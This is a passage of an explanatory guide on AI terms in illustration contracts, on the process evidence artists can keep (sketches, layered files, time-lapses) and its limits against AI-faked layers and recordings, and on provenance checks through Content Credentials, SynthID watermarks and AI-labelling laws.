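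If nobody agrees the AI terms before work starts, people who weren't responsible for the use of AI can suffer for it. The Australian Society of Authors describes how a New Zealand literary prize dropped authors from contention because their books had AI-generated covers, even though the authors hadn't known about the AI.

A warranty of originality doesn't replace a warranty about AI use. IP Helpdesk's *Use of AI tools and stock images by designers in outsourced works* (2024), advice from a European Commission service, suggests that designers guarantee their work is original, meaning not copied from existing work. Such a guarantee would have helped the Spanish region of Castilla y León, whose new tourism logo turned out to be almost identical to a stock image. But an AI-generated picture of a lighthouse may not be similar enough to any existing picture to count as a copy, so it might not breach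 the guarantee. It is also unclear whether the illustrator would have to be the author, because the Helpdesk's sample wording leaves the definition of "original" to national law. The Australian Society of Authors takes the stricter view that nobody can warrant fully generated work as their own original.

Murphy quotes another creative services agreement in which the supplier warrants that any AI output it used has enough human creativity for copyright protection. Few illustrators could judge this, since even the Copyright Office decides it case by case. Murphy asks how the client would prove that such a warranty was false. The publisher would have the same difficulty with a "no generated imagery" warranty if it had only a flat PNG of a lighthouse. The illustrator could break the warranty with little risk of being caught, and if she were wrongly accused of breaking it, she would have no agreed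 way to defend herself.

### Records and the time for raising doubts

A separate duty to keep records makes the agreement easier to enforce. The publisher may never be able to prove who made the clouds, but anyone can check whether the illustrator has produced the three progress pictures she promised. Illustration Québec recommends asking artists directly how they work, and suggests a contract clause guaranteeing their creative process. Such a clause should name the files, say who will keep them, and let the artist show a layered file without handing it over. The parties have to agree on these records before work starts, because the artist can't record the process once the painting is finished.

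The contract also needs a deadline for the publisher to raise doubts. Without one, the publisher generally has six years under English law to sue for breach of contract, and by then the illustrator may have lost her files. A very short deadline would be unfair to the publisher, because some evidence appears late. The zine designer found the "AI" tag more than a year after buying the drawings. One compromise is a short period for doubts about the picture itself and a longer one for new information, such as a tag that appears on a stock site. The illustrator then has to keep her files only until the longer period ends.

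### Redoing the work, refunds and limits on liability

The simplest remedy is to replace the generated part. Hooded Horse quickly patched the icons out of its game, and says its ban is meant to keep such material out rather than to punish developers. Repainting part of a digital cover may take the illustrator a day. A refund makes more sense if she refuses to repaint, or if she lied and the publisher no longer trusts her work. The IP Helpdesk says that a clause on using AI or stock images without consent may give the client the right to reclaim its payments and seek damages.

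Indemnities can cost an illustrator far more than her fee. The Helpdesk's sample clause makes the designer cover "any claims" over intellectual property that arise from AI-generated or stock content, with no upper limit. Murphy quotes a client's version that also covers alleged infringement, so a supplier could have to pay legal bills for a groundless accusation. If a claim forces the publisher to pulp 1,000 copies that cost £3 each to print, an uncapped indemnity could make the illustrator pay £3,000 plus legal fees on a job that earned her £600. Many freelancers couldn't pay this, so the indemnity would protect the publisher much less than it appeared to.

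Clients argue that the supplier can avoid AI and charges partly for taking on the risk. Suppliers reply that they aren't insurance companies and that clients benefit from the faster, cheaper work. Murphy also quotes a supplier's clause under which a client who approves an AI tool accepts all the risk of using it. This clause goes too far if the illustrator deliberately uses the tool to copy another artist, and Murphy would keep the supplier responsible for intentional infringement. It seems fair for the publisher to bear the ordinary risk of AI uses it approved and for the illustrator to answer for those she hid, with her liability capped at a fixed amount unless she was dishonest.

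### Terms that bind the client

Artists need these terms too. The agency Jacky Winter asks clients to mention any rules about AI at the briefing stage, because some companies ban it entirely and the artist needs to know before she starts sketching. It also asks clients whether they plan to use AI themselves. The terms should also cover generated pictures in the brief, because an illustrator who receives one without a label may copy part of it in good faith and then wrongly confirm that nothing in her design came from a generator.

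The other main term concerns what the client does with the artist's work. In late 2024 Jacky Winter added a clause forbidding clients to train AI systems on finished pieces. But some clients were also feeding an artist's existing work into a generator to make pictures for a brief, occasionally before the artist had agreed to take the job. Others used AI to animate or reformat finished art, and in some cases the agency learned of it only when the campaign went live. Its 2025 policy therefore also forbids clients to alter art, including sketches and roughs, with AI tools or upload it to AI platforms without written permission. Several illustration agencies had already adopted a clause, published by itsme.biz, that requires the illustrator's consent before a client uses technology that can imitate her style.

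Clients can also breach an overly broad clause by accident. Murphy mocks a licence that bars "indirectly" using a film clip with AI, because the media companies that run an advertisement will all have AI somewhere in their software. A clearer clause forbids the specific uses artists object to, such as completing a sketch with a generator or uploading a layered file to one.

The terms should also cover AI detectors, because many of them are websites where the user uploads the picture. The Australian Society of Authors says that publishers shouldn't put an author's or illustrator's submission into AI detection tools without permission, and warns that these tools are unreliable. A publisher that wants to use one should say so at the start.

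Artists should likewise agree not to upload the client's material to consumer AI systems without permission. The Authors Guild's clauses put this restriction on publishers that handle an author's manuscript, and a publisher that sends an unpublished novel to a cover artist will want the same commitment. So will private commissioners who send artists their own character designs.

Some publishers may resist putting AI terms in writing. The Australian Society of Authors advises against leaving AI out of the contract, because doing so could lead to disputes.

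### Plain terms for a £600 book cover

The publisher and illustrator agree on three payments of £200: one at the start, one when the publisher approves the rough painting, and one 14 days after delivery. Their AI terms could read as follows.

1. The illustrator may look at AI-generated pictures for ideas. She may not trace them, paint over them or put any part of them in the cover, however much she edits it. She may not use generative fill or have a generator finish her sketch. She may use ordinary tools for selecting, resizing, smoothing brush strokes and correcting colour.
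2. If she wants to make an exception, she asks by email first. If she breaks term 1 by mistake and says so before the last payment, she repaints that part and owes nothing more.
3. When she delivers the cover, she confirms in writing that she has kept to term 1. If she uses stock images or hires a helper, she gets a written statement that no generative AI went into their work and keeps a dated copy. If the statement turns out to be wrong, she replaces the material and owes nothing more.
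4. She sends her first sketches, the rough painting and two later progress pictures as she works. She keeps the layered file for a year and will open it on a video call if the publisher asks. She doesn't have to hand it over.
5. The publisher raises any doubt within 14 days of delivery and says which part of the picture worries it. After that it may raise a doubt only if it learns something new, and only within a year of delivery.
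6. The publisher has to show that a breach is more likely than not. A detector's score is not enough. If the illustrator can't produce the records in term 4, she gives up the last £200, even if nobody can show that she used AI.
7. If the cover breaks term 1, she repaints the affected part within three weeks. If she doesn't, or if she hid the AI on purpose, she refunds everything the publisher has paid and the publisher stops using the cover.
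8. Apart from a refund, the most she can owe is £600, even if somebody sues the publisher over the cover. This limit doesn't apply if she lied.
9. The publisher labels any AI-generated pictures in its brief. It won't put her sketches, files or finished cover into an AI program, including a detector, unless she agrees in writing. She treats the manuscript in the same way.

Under these terms, the generated clouds are a breach, and the illustrator would have known this before she started. If she admitted using them before the last payment, she would spend an afternoon repainting them. If she had bought a rain texture from a stock site and the site later tagged it as AI, her screenshot would protect her from owing a refund. The most an honest but careless illustrator could lose is £1,200, which is the refund plus the £600 limit.

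The publisher accepts some risk in return. If it had already printed 1,000 copies at £3 each, it could recover at most £600 of the £3,000 from an illustrator who hadn't lied. It is therefore safer to look at the progress pictures, and ask for the video call if there are any doubts, before sending the cover to the printer. A publisher planning a much larger print run might reasonably ask for a higher limit, but it should expect to pay more than £600 for the cover.

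## Collecting evidence while the picture is being made

In 2023 the Japanese manga illustrator Rui Araizumi faced accusations of selling AI-generated art after posting pictures in an unfamiliar style. Araizumi responded with videos and screenshots of the layered working files. Automaton's *Famous Japanese illustrator accused of using AI generated art* (2023) treated this as proof that the accusation was false. In December 2025 the freelancer Sean Dove answered similar doubts about a picture for *Fortnite* by showing his process on Instagram. Push Square's *Fortnite Artist Fights Back Against Generative AI Accusations from Fans* (2025) also found the evidence convincing.

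Artists can still answer doubts this way. But AI models can now produce layers and drawing sequences from a finished picture, so a commissioner has to check more carefully what the records contain and when she received them. Suppose she has ordered a £60 portrait of her game character, an old knight holding up a lantern.

### Sketches and staged approvals

The earliest evidence is the artist's rough sketches, which show her trying out ideas, such as the lantern on the left, the lantern on the right, or the knight seen from below. The sketches take almost no extra time, because most artists draw them anyway, and they reveal nothing private. A convincing set includes ideas the artist dropped. It also contains construction lines, which are guide lines for placing things, such as an oval for the skull or a line through both shoulders. A sketch that already has every dent in the knight's helmet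 is weaker evidence, because somebody could have traced it from the finished picture.

Staged approvals add dates and the commissioner's decisions to the evidence. If the commissioner picks the second sketch on Monday and asks for a larger lantern, the rough painting she receives on Thursday should show that composition with a larger lantern. The message history records the order of events, and neither side can easily change it later. The main drawback for the artist is having to wait for the commissioner's reply before continuing.

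Artists also take a risk when they show unfinished work. Kotaku Australia (2022) described how a viewer watched an artist paint *Genshin Impact* fan art on a livestream, completed the unfinished picture with an image generator and posted it first. The viewer then demanded credit from the artist. It is safer to send roughs privately, at a small size and with the artist's name across them, than to show them publicly.

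### How to read a layered file

Parka Blogs calls showing the layers possibly the easiest proof an artist can give, and the least time-consuming. The main drawback is that it exposes her work, which she can limit by sharing her screen instead of sending the file. A screenshot of the layer list is even quicker, but it is weaker evidence than watching her switch the layers on and off.

The commissioner should hide the finished knight's layers from the top down. The glint on the helmet disappears first, then the shadows, the flat colours and the lines, until only the rough sketch is left. Beneath a finished eye, she would expect underpainting, the broad patches of colour and shade an artist puts down before the detail. The sketch beneath that may place the eye slightly higher or give it a different shape, because first sketches rarely match the final edges everywhere.

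The places where objects overlap in a layered file are also useful evidence. An artist who paints a lantern on its own layer often continues the cloak a little way behind it, but only roughly, because nobody will see that part. The file might also contain corrections, such as a patch over an earlier jawline or a hidden layer with an abandoned helmet.

Many files from honest artists contain none of this. Some painters work on a single layer, and others merge their layers as they go to keep the file small. In those cases, earlier saved versions of the picture are better evidence.

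### How to read a recording

A time-lapse is a speeded-up replay of the canvas. Some painting programs record one automatically, but in others the artist has to turn on recording before starting. Parka Blogs warns that time-lapses take more effort than showing layers and use a lot of storage, and complains that making one purely as proof takes the joy out of drawing. An advantage is that a time-lapse of the canvas doesn't show the artist's face, room or other work.

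A convincing time-lapse starts with a blank canvas, includes the mistakes and ends with the finished picture that was delivered. The commissioner should pause it often, and it helps to follow one difficult detail, such as the knight's fingers around the lantern handle, from the first line to the last highlight. Most artists search for a shape with several loose lines, erase some, and redraw a finger that looks wrong. They may flip the canvas to check the proportions, or move the whole arm after painting half of it. At some point the recording should also match the rough painting she received on Thursday.

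VGen's *How to tell if an image is created with Generative AI* warns that time-lapses are "not definitive proof", because careful editing can hide that an artist traced an AI-generated picture. Some software makes this easy. In Procreate, a popular iPad painting app, an artist can import a picture as a private layer, which the time-lapse leaves out. The feature also has innocent uses, such as keeping a client's family photo out of a public video.

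A recording of the whole screen would show that imported picture, along with the menus and any reference windows. It may also capture private messages and other clients' unpublished work, so the artist should close everything else first. The recording still wouldn't show a generated picture open on her phone.

A camera over the desk can help by showing the artist's hand moving as the strokes appear. In the strictest arrangement that Shen and colleagues describe, one device streamed the screen and another filmed the artist's hands, tablet and desk. Some people also limited the screen's brightness, because an overexposed view could hide a reference picture under the drawing. Few ordinary commissions justify this much surveillance, and one accused artist refused to show their hands and surroundings because they found the demand degrading.

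A short clip of the work being made can be enough to convince a friendly audience. In October 2026, viewers concluded that a brief cartoon sequence in an Olivia Rodrigo music video was AI-generated. Her official fan account responded by posting behind-the-scenes footage of the hand-drawn characters. Creative Bloq's *Olivia Rodrigo just showed creatives how to deal with false design allegations* praised the response.

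### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

Experienced commissioners look for signs that the artist began with a finished picture and worked backwards, but honest artists can produce any of these signs too.

| Warning sign | Who names it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refined detail with no underpainting beneath it | An accuser interviewed by Shen and colleagues | The artist merged the layers, or painted the detail directly |
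| A recording that starts at clean line work | An accuser interviewed by Shen and colleagues | She sketched on paper or in another file, or forgot to start recording |
| A draft that hardly changes | An accuser interviewed by Shen and colleagues | She has drawn the character many times, or solved the problems in earlier sketches |
| A sudden change of style or skill within the recording | VGen | She tried a new technique, or came back to the picture after a long break |

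For example, some people think the French illustrator David Revoy's inconsistent technique is a sign of AI. In *Frequent A.I Questions*, he answers that he loves to experiment.

Scrutiny can also lead artists to work in ways that raise more suspicion. Shen and colleagues heard that artists drawing under scrutiny sometimes avoided ordinary corrections because they feared that changing a line would look suspicious. But in another case, an accuser distrusted a video because the artist had changed so little at the drafting stage.

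A commissioner who notices a possible sign of AI use should therefore ask about it before concluding anything. If the recording starts at line work, the artist may be able to send a photo of the paper sketch within a minute. If she has nothing to send, that doesn't prove she used AI. McLennan points out in *It's Getting Expensive to Prove You're a Human Artist* that some artists document everything while others work without notes.

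### Layers and drawing sequences made by AI

Process evidence used to be convincing mostly because it was a by-product of drawing, so faking it took nearly as much work as making the picture. Hackaday recommended that artists keep such evidence but warned that AI might one day generate progress pictures, or even a fake screen recording.

In July 2024, Boing Boing's *AI tool generates fake painting timelapses lets cat out of bag* (2024) reported on Paints-Undo, a set of models that take a finished picture and output a sequence of steps for drawing it. The steps can include sketching, inking, flipping the canvas and even changing the whole idea. A recording that shows a change of mind is therefore no longer good evidence on its own that a person was thinking.

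Models that separate layers followed in 2025. *LayerD* (2025) splits flat graphic designs into editable layers, including designs made by an image generator. *From Inpainting to Layer Decomposition* (2025) describes a model that lifts an object out of a picture, fills in the background behind it, and can complete parts of the object that something else was covering. So a commissioner who finds more cloak behind the knight's lantern can't be sure that an artist painted it. *Qwen-Image-Layered* (2025) can produce layers from a finished picture or from a text prompt alone, and its developers trained it with up to 20 layers per picture.

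These systems mostly separate one object from another, such as the lantern from the knight. An anime illustrator's file is more likely to separate lines, colours and light. *Workflow-Aware Structured Layer Decomposition for Illustration Production* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts Qwen-Image-Layered to divide an anime picture into line art, flat colour, highlights and shadows, which takes about two minutes on one professional graphics card. The model was meant to make pictures easier to edit, but its output looks much like part of an artist's working file.

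The researchers trained the model on only 45 pictures of single characters, at 768 by 1,152 pixels. That resolution is too low for a printed book cover unless another program enlarges the picture. The model's outlines are clean, with no construction lines or discarded details, such as a helmet the artist drew and later removed. A file that contains only those four tidy layers is now weak evidence that a person made the picture, and a messy sketch that differs from the final version is somewhat stronger evidence.

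To make their training data, the researchers generated characters with Stable Diffusion, had professional artists refine them, and then had an artist rebuild each picture as a layered Photoshop file. A skilled person can therefore make a convincing layered file from a generated picture by hand. This takes far longer than two minutes, but it may be quicker than designing and painting the picture from scratch.

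Fake recordings have improved too. In *Loomis Painter*, Pobitzer, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out to make painting tutorials. They collected 737 videos of people working in acrylic, oil and pencil, and trained a video model on them in reverse. The model learned to start with a finished picture and remove paint until the canvas was blank. Playing its output backwards gives a video of the picture being painted.

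Seventeen professional artists, art students and educators rated 30-second videos of six artworks from 1 to 5. For overall realism, real recordings averaged 4.3, Loomis Painter 3.7 and Paints-Undo 1.6. The comparison puts Paints-Undo at a disadvantage because its developers designed it for anime-style digital art. For one of the pencil drawings, the raters scored the generated video slightly higher than the real one, 4.3 against 4.1. For a complex painting, they scored the real recording one point higher.

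These scores don't show how many people the videos would fool, because the raters judged realism and didn't have to pick out the fakes. The clips were also short, and the model works at a low resolution. A full-length recording that the commissioner can pause anywhere is harder to fake. According to *Birth of a Painting* (2025), generated painting videos often lack consistency from frame to frame, and the picture tends to change in patches instead of stroke by stroke. A commissioner can look for these flaws by playing the video slowly, but newer models may not have them. A genuine time-lapse can also change in patches if the program saves a frame only every few seconds or the artist uses a fill tool.

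Once a picture is finished, a model may be able to derive from it anything the artist could send as evidence. Some of the people Shen and colleagues interviewed believed that layer files and process videos had already lost credibility for this reason. Records that reached the commissioner at different times are harder to fake, especially if her own choices affected them. Even so, a dishonest artist could generate the knight on the first day, derive a sketch from it, and send the sketch before the finished picture.

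### Unexpected changes and live calls

An unexpected revision request makes that plan harder. Suppose the commissioner approves the rough painting, then asks for the knight to look over his shoulder and lower the lantern. The new version has to change the pose while keeping his face, his armour and the artist's style. A few years ago this would have exposed many people who relied on a generator. Image-editing models can now make many such changes from a written instruction, so a good revision that arrives the next morning proves little. The commissioner should also request only changes they want, because it isn't fair to waste an artist's time on a trick.

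A short live call provides stronger evidence. The artist shares her screen and opens the working file. The commissioner chooses an area, watches her hide the layers there, and asks her to rough out a small change on the spot. One person Shen and colleagues interviewed thought ten minutes of sketching could be enough to expose an obvious case of AI use. The formal drawing wagers in that community also rely on surprise requests, with much more at stake.

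The artist has to schedule time for the call and may find it stressful. She doesn't need to show her face, and the commissioner shouldn't record the call without her permission. An honest artist may draw badly while being watched, so her familiarity with the file matters more than a shaky line.

A dishonest artist can still pass the call. People in the study pointed out that a stand-in could do the drawing, or that the artist could look at a reference off camera. A skilled artist who used AI only to save time could also redraw the picture convincingly. The call mainly tests whether this person could have done the work. It is more useful halfway through the commission than after delivery, because the commissioner can later check that the final picture was developed from the file she saw.

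### A routine for a £60 portrait

If the artist wants to earn £20 an hour, she can spend three hours on a £60 portrait. Collecting evidence for half an hour would use a sixth of that time, so the evidence should come from records she makes anyway.

The artist sends two or three quick sketches of the knight and starts painting only after the commissioner has chosen one. She then sends the rough painting for approval. If her program can record a time-lapse automatically, she leaves the recording on. At delivery she sends a screenshot of the layer list, or a short clip in which she hides the layers one at a time. This might take an extra ten minutes. She and the commissioner have a ten-minute call only if the commissioner has a specific doubt that can't be resolved from these records.

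Collecting evidence while the picture is being made should catch somebody who types a prompt and sends the result, and it gives an honest artist something to show if a stranger later accuses her. It won't stop a cheat who has automated the whole process.

### A routine for a £3,000 cover

Now suppose a publisher commissions a £3,000 cover showing a harbour town at night. At £40 an hour, the fee pays for 75 hours of work, and three hours of record-keeping would use only 4% of it. The artist should still include that time in her quote. The two sides could agree on the following steps:

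1. The artist sends several sketches of the harbour. The publisher chooses one by email and gives its reasons, so that the next version has to respond to them.
2. She saves a new copy of the file at the end of each working day and records a full-length time-lapse from the blank canvas onwards.
3. Halfway through, they have a 15-minute call. The publisher picks part of the picture, looks at its layers and asks for a small change that it actually wants, such as moving a boat.
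4. Before the cover goes to the printer, she opens the final file on a second call. The publisher checks that the boat it discussed is there and that the daily copies lead up to the finished painting.

A desk camera is unnecessary unless both sides want one. The publisher should focus mostly on the first call, when it is still easy to change course.

After a dispute about AI and Square Enix's cover art for a *Kingdom Hearts* collection, May (2026), in *The Square Enix AI fiasco convinces me we all need to start*, urged creative workers to document their process. The harbour artist's archive should contain:

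- the brief, the client's reference pictures and the emails approving each stage
- all the sketches, including rejected ones and photos of anything on paper
- the daily copies, the final layered file and the full-length time-lapse
- licences and dated statements for stock images or a helper's work.

She should keep a second copy somewhere other than her computer and leave the originals untouched, because re-saving an old file can change its date. Signed editing histories can make the dates more trustworthy if her software supports them. If she plans to enter the picture in competitions, she may want to keep the archive past the contract's deadline for raising doubts. For example, Writers of the Future's *Illustrator Contest Rules* allow the organisers to request source files or reference material at any time.

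Even a good archive may not satisfy everyone. Revoy now records every step of his work, but he reports in *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI* (2026) that people still accuse him of using AI. McLennan describes a similar case involving the Commonwealth Foundation's short story prize. The foundation spent a month examining the winners' drafts and outlines and cleared the writers, but its publishing partner, Granta, still ended the partnership.

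The publisher and the artist can at least agree beforehand on which records will be enough. Hackaday reports that the artist Mizkai cooperated with an art contest's requests for proof and was allowed into the public vote, but the organisers disqualified her for "insufficient evidence" after voting closed.

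## Checking the file for provenance data and watermarks

A delivered picture sometimes carries information about its origin, which a commissioner can check in a few minutes. The file may contain provenance data, a record of where the picture came from and how someone edited it. The pixels may also contain a watermark, an invisible signal that an image generator adds so that software can recognise its output later.

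Provenance data or a watermark showing that a generator produced the file is strong evidence, but the commissioner learns very little from finding neither, because many models add no mark and ordinary handling can destroy one.

### Ordinary file metadata

Most picture files store some plain text, called metadata, alongside the pixels. The usual formats are EXIF, which mainly holds camera settings; IPTC, which holds captions and credits; and XMP, which can hold almost anything, including the name of the editing program. The commissioner can see some of this text in the file's properties. It might name Photoshop and give the date of the last save, for example. Some programs for running Stable Diffusion on a home computer also save the prompt inside the PNG, and an artist hiding their use of AI may forget to remove it.

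An image-generator prompt in the file would call for an explanation. The name of a painting program is much weaker evidence that a person made the picture, because a generated picture that someone opened and saved in Photoshop could carry it too. Anyone can also rewrite ordinary metadata with free software, and the file won't show the change.

### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials are provenance data that people can't alter without detection. They follow an open standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

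1. **Recording.** While the artist paints the dragon, a program that supports the standard notes actions such as creating the canvas, importing a picture or using an AI tool. An image generator records instead that a model made the picture. One field, C2PA explains, distinguishes files that a model generated entirely from those that AI enhanced, a device captured or a person edited.
2. **Hashing.** At export, the program calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the picture's data. If someone later changes a single pixel, the code no longer matches.
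3. **Signing.** The program combines the record and the hash, and signs them with a private key, a secret number that belongs to the program or its maker. It usually stores the result inside the picture file.
4. **Checking.** The commissioner opens the file in a viewer that supports the standard. The viewer recalculates the hash, checks the signature with a matching public key, and looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones.

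The signatures use the same kind of digital certificate as secure websites, because C2PA (2025) preferred established technology. Programs can also copy ordinary metadata into the signed record, which protects the copy from later changes.

A successful check means that a known program signed the record and that nobody has altered the record or the picture since. The record may still be incomplete or false. If the artist crops the dragon in a program that doesn't support Content Credentials, the hash will no longer match and the check will fail. Because a failed check can have an innocent cause like this, the commissioner should ask for the original export. If the artist later re-exports the cropped picture from a program that does support Content Credentials, the new signature will be valid, but the history may not mention the crop.

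The record also lists any pictures the artist imported, which the standard calls ingredients. If an ingredient has its own Content Credentials, the program checks them at import and stores the result. The commissioner usually can't repeat that check, because most finished files don't include the original ingredient. If an ingredient has no credentials, the record can show that the artist imported the picture but not where it came from.

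### How a pixel watermark works

A screenshot of the dragon would not include its Content Credentials, because they are stored separately from the pixels. A watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the picture. The most widely used watermark is probably Google DeepMind's SynthID, which had marked over 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID*.

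*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks that work as a pair. An encoder very slightly changes the pixels of a finished picture, and a decoder estimates whether the encoder has marked a given picture, without needing the original picture or the prompt. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, the same system can mark the output of many different generators.

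The researchers train both networks together. The encoder *f* turns a picture *x* into a marked version *f(x)*, and the decoder *g* distinguishes marked pictures from unmarked ones. Training minimizes the decoder's mistakes while keeping the visible difference between the two versions, *d(x, f(x))*, below a limit *ε*. The researchers also randomly alter the pictures during training so that the decoder learns to find the mark after everyday changes such as resizing and compression. A higher *ε* would help the mark survive more changes, but people might start to see it.

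To test whether the mark was visible, team members tried to pick out the marked version of an image from a side-by-side pair. They aimed for a success rate of about 40–60%, close to guessing. They also asked outside raters to look for flaws in single pictures, since ordinary users rarely have both versions.

The decoder reports a watermark when its score passes a threshold. A lower threshold finds more of the damaged watermarks but causes more false alarms. The paper compares rival watermarks with a version of SynthID for outside partners, using a threshold at which one in 1,000 unmarked pictures causes a false alarm. At that threshold, a commission platform that checked 50,000 human-made pictures would wrongly flag about 50 of them. Google's public checks may use a different threshold.

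Black-and-white images, pixel art, sparse drawings and logos with a few flat colours are hard to watermark invisibly, according to Gowal and colleagues. Many commissions look like this, including chat emotes and line-art portraits. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says a check may give an unclear result if a picture has too little detail to watermark or the AI edit was very small. A generated dragon with hundreds of scales is more likely to carry a readable mark than a generated pixel-art avatar. A small patch of AI-made sky behind a hand-painted dragon could easily go undetected.

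### Which tools add or read the marks

OpenAI has attached Content Credentials to its generated images since 2024. It added SynthID watermarks in May 2026 and opened a public checking tool, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Google puts SynthID watermarks in its AI-generated images. In November 2025 it began attaching Content Credentials to images from its Nano Banana Pro model, according to C# Corner's *Google Expands AI Transparency with SynthID Detection in Gemini*.

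Support in drawing programs is patchier, even among Adobe's own. Behance's *What is Content Credentials (Beta)?* describes a beta feature in Photoshop that attaches an editing history at export. In February 2026, an Illustrator user with 30 years' experience of the program asked on Adobe's forum for a way to show clients that no AI had gone into the artwork (remjam (2026), in *Feature Request*). The accepted answer was that recent versions of Illustrator keep existing Content Credentials but add none to new artwork.

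| Tool | What it adds or reads in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API | Add Content Credentials and SynthID to supported images |
| Google's Nano Banana Pro | Adds Content Credentials and SynthID |
| Photoshop | Can attach a signed editing history at export |
| Illustrator | Keeps existing Content Credentials but adds none to new artwork |
| Adobe Fresco | Can attach Content Credentials, including a "Created without generative AI" label |
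| Adobe Content Authenticity | Signs a picture with the artist's name and accounts, and reads Content Credentials |
| OpenAI's checking tool | Reads both kinds of mark, but only from OpenAI |
| Google's Gemini app | Reads SynthID marks from Google AI, and Content Credentials |

OpenAI's *Content provenance* says that its tool doesn't currently detect other companies' output, so the commissioner may need to try more than one checker. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* says that the app looks for a SynthID watermark but also uses "its own reasoning". She should rely on what it reports about the watermark, not on the rest of its answer. Both checks involve uploading the picture to an AI company, so she should get the artist's permission first if their agreement restricts this.

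### When a check finds an AI mark

If OpenAI's tool finds a mark in the dragon file, an OpenAI product almost certainly generated or exported that copy. An artist who promised not to use AI then has something to explain. But the result doesn't show who used the product or how much of the picture it changed. OpenAI describes the marks as signs that its tools "processed" a file. The artist might have painted the whole dragon and then asked ChatGPT to remove a smudge. That could still break a strict agreement but would be much less serious than generating the dragon.

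The commissioner should check the exact file she received from the artist, because other copies may have been altered. If a fan finds the finished dragon online, has ChatGPT recolour it and posts the new version, that copy may carry a watermark that the artist's file never had. Anyone who checks it could then wrongly accuse the artist. Gowal and colleagues also treat forged watermarks as a threat, but forgery seems an unlikely explanation for a mark in a file that came straight from the artist.

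Content Credentials can give more detail than a watermark, but they can also mislead. For example, a commissioner might send a ChatGPT picture of a clock tower with her brief, and the artist might keep it in a corner of the canvas while working. The editing history might then list an AI-made ingredient even though the artist deleted the picture before export. That entry alone would not prove that the artist used AI to make the commissioned piece.

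### When a check finds nothing

A generated image can pass every check. OpenAI says its own images may show no mark because they are older than the marking system, came from an unsupported product, or lost their marks during uploading, editing or conversion. The picture could also come from another company's generator, or from a model on the artist's own computer that adds no mark. People can also remove marks deliberately. The Content Credentials standard allows some lost credentials to be recovered by using a watermark or a stored fingerprint of the picture to find a copy of the record online, but this works only if somebody stored a copy.

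A dragon painted entirely by hand may also have no Content Credentials, because many artists don't use them. The commissioner shouldn't hold that against the artist. C2PA answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust media without credentials, but adds that nobody should judge a file purely on whether it has them.

An artist with a signed editing history can use it to support her account of how she made the work. It might show that she created a blank canvas, painted for several sessions and exported the file she delivered. Such a history is much harder to fake afterwards than ordinary metadata.

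The artist could still cheat. If she pasted in a generated dragon that carried no credentials, the history would show only an import of unknown origin. Like a screen recording, it also wouldn't show that she was copying a generated dragon displayed on her phone.

### What the EU's marking rules require

Since August 2026, European and American laws have required many companies to mark the output of their AI generators. These laws should make marks more common, but they rarely require freelancers to tell private clients that they used AI.

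In the EU, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark generated pictures in a form that software can read. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises the amending regulation, published in July, that gave them the extra time. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

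The duty has gaps that matter for commissions. It exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's input. Open-source systems are not exempt, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) only encourage developers of bare models to build in marking. An artist who downloads a model and runs it at home may therefore get unmarked pictures.

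A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with Article 50, and generally asks them to use more than one layer of marking. The European Commission counted 266 signatories on 18 November 2026, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Black Forest Labs (which makes the Flux image models) and the anime generator PixAi. Midjourney, Stability AI and Adobe were not on the list, but they must still obey Article 50, and their pictures may still carry marks.

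A freelancer who uses a generator is usually a deployer, the Act's term for someone who uses an AI system professionally. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deep fakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission's guidelines give dragons as an example of a subject too unrealistic to count. The Berlin artist therefore wouldn't break this rule if she generated the whole picture without disclosing it, although she might well be breaking her contract.

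A photorealistic portrait of the client's grandfather would be a harder case. If the artist generated it, she might have to disclose that in a way the client could see without special software, so the generator's hidden mark would not be enough. Works that are evidently artistic get a lighter rule, but the artist would still have to disclose the AI in some suitable way. Under the guidelines, authenticity can also concern a picture's "source or creation process", which a client who believed she was buying a hand-painted portrait could cite in her argument. But the guidelines aren't binding, and much depends on the facts of each case.

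The rules can apply to artists outside the EU who expect someone to use the picture in the EU. A company that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. If a company controls how a freelancer uses a generator on its behalf, the duty can fall on the company instead of the freelancer.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It covers generative AI services with more than a million monthly visitors or users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). These services must put a hidden mark in their output, let users add a visible one, and provide a public detection tool. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) places these duties on whoever "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" the system, so they don't apply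 to a freelancer who only uses ChatGPT to make a picture.

From January 2027, *California Assembly Bill 853* also requires large online platforms to check the content they distribute for standard provenance data. This could help buyers who find artists through social media, if the files still contain that data. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that lawmakers are already considering changes to several of the requirements.

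Since September 2025, China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have required generator services to put hidden labels in a file's metadata and, in many cases, visible labels on the picture. People who post generated content on online platforms must declare it. An artist who advertises with a generated picture on Xiaohongshu would therefore have to declare it, but sending the same picture privately to a client doesn't appear to trigger this duty. The Measures also forbid maliciously deleting or hiding labels.

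### Human-made labels and certificates

Some artists prefer to attach a statement that they made the picture themselves. Adobe's drawing app Fresco offers the label "Created without generative AI" for this purpose, according to Adobe's *Content Credentials in Fresco*. The label is part of the picture's signed Content Credentials, so a viewer can detect later tampering, but the signature can't show whether the artist's statement is true.

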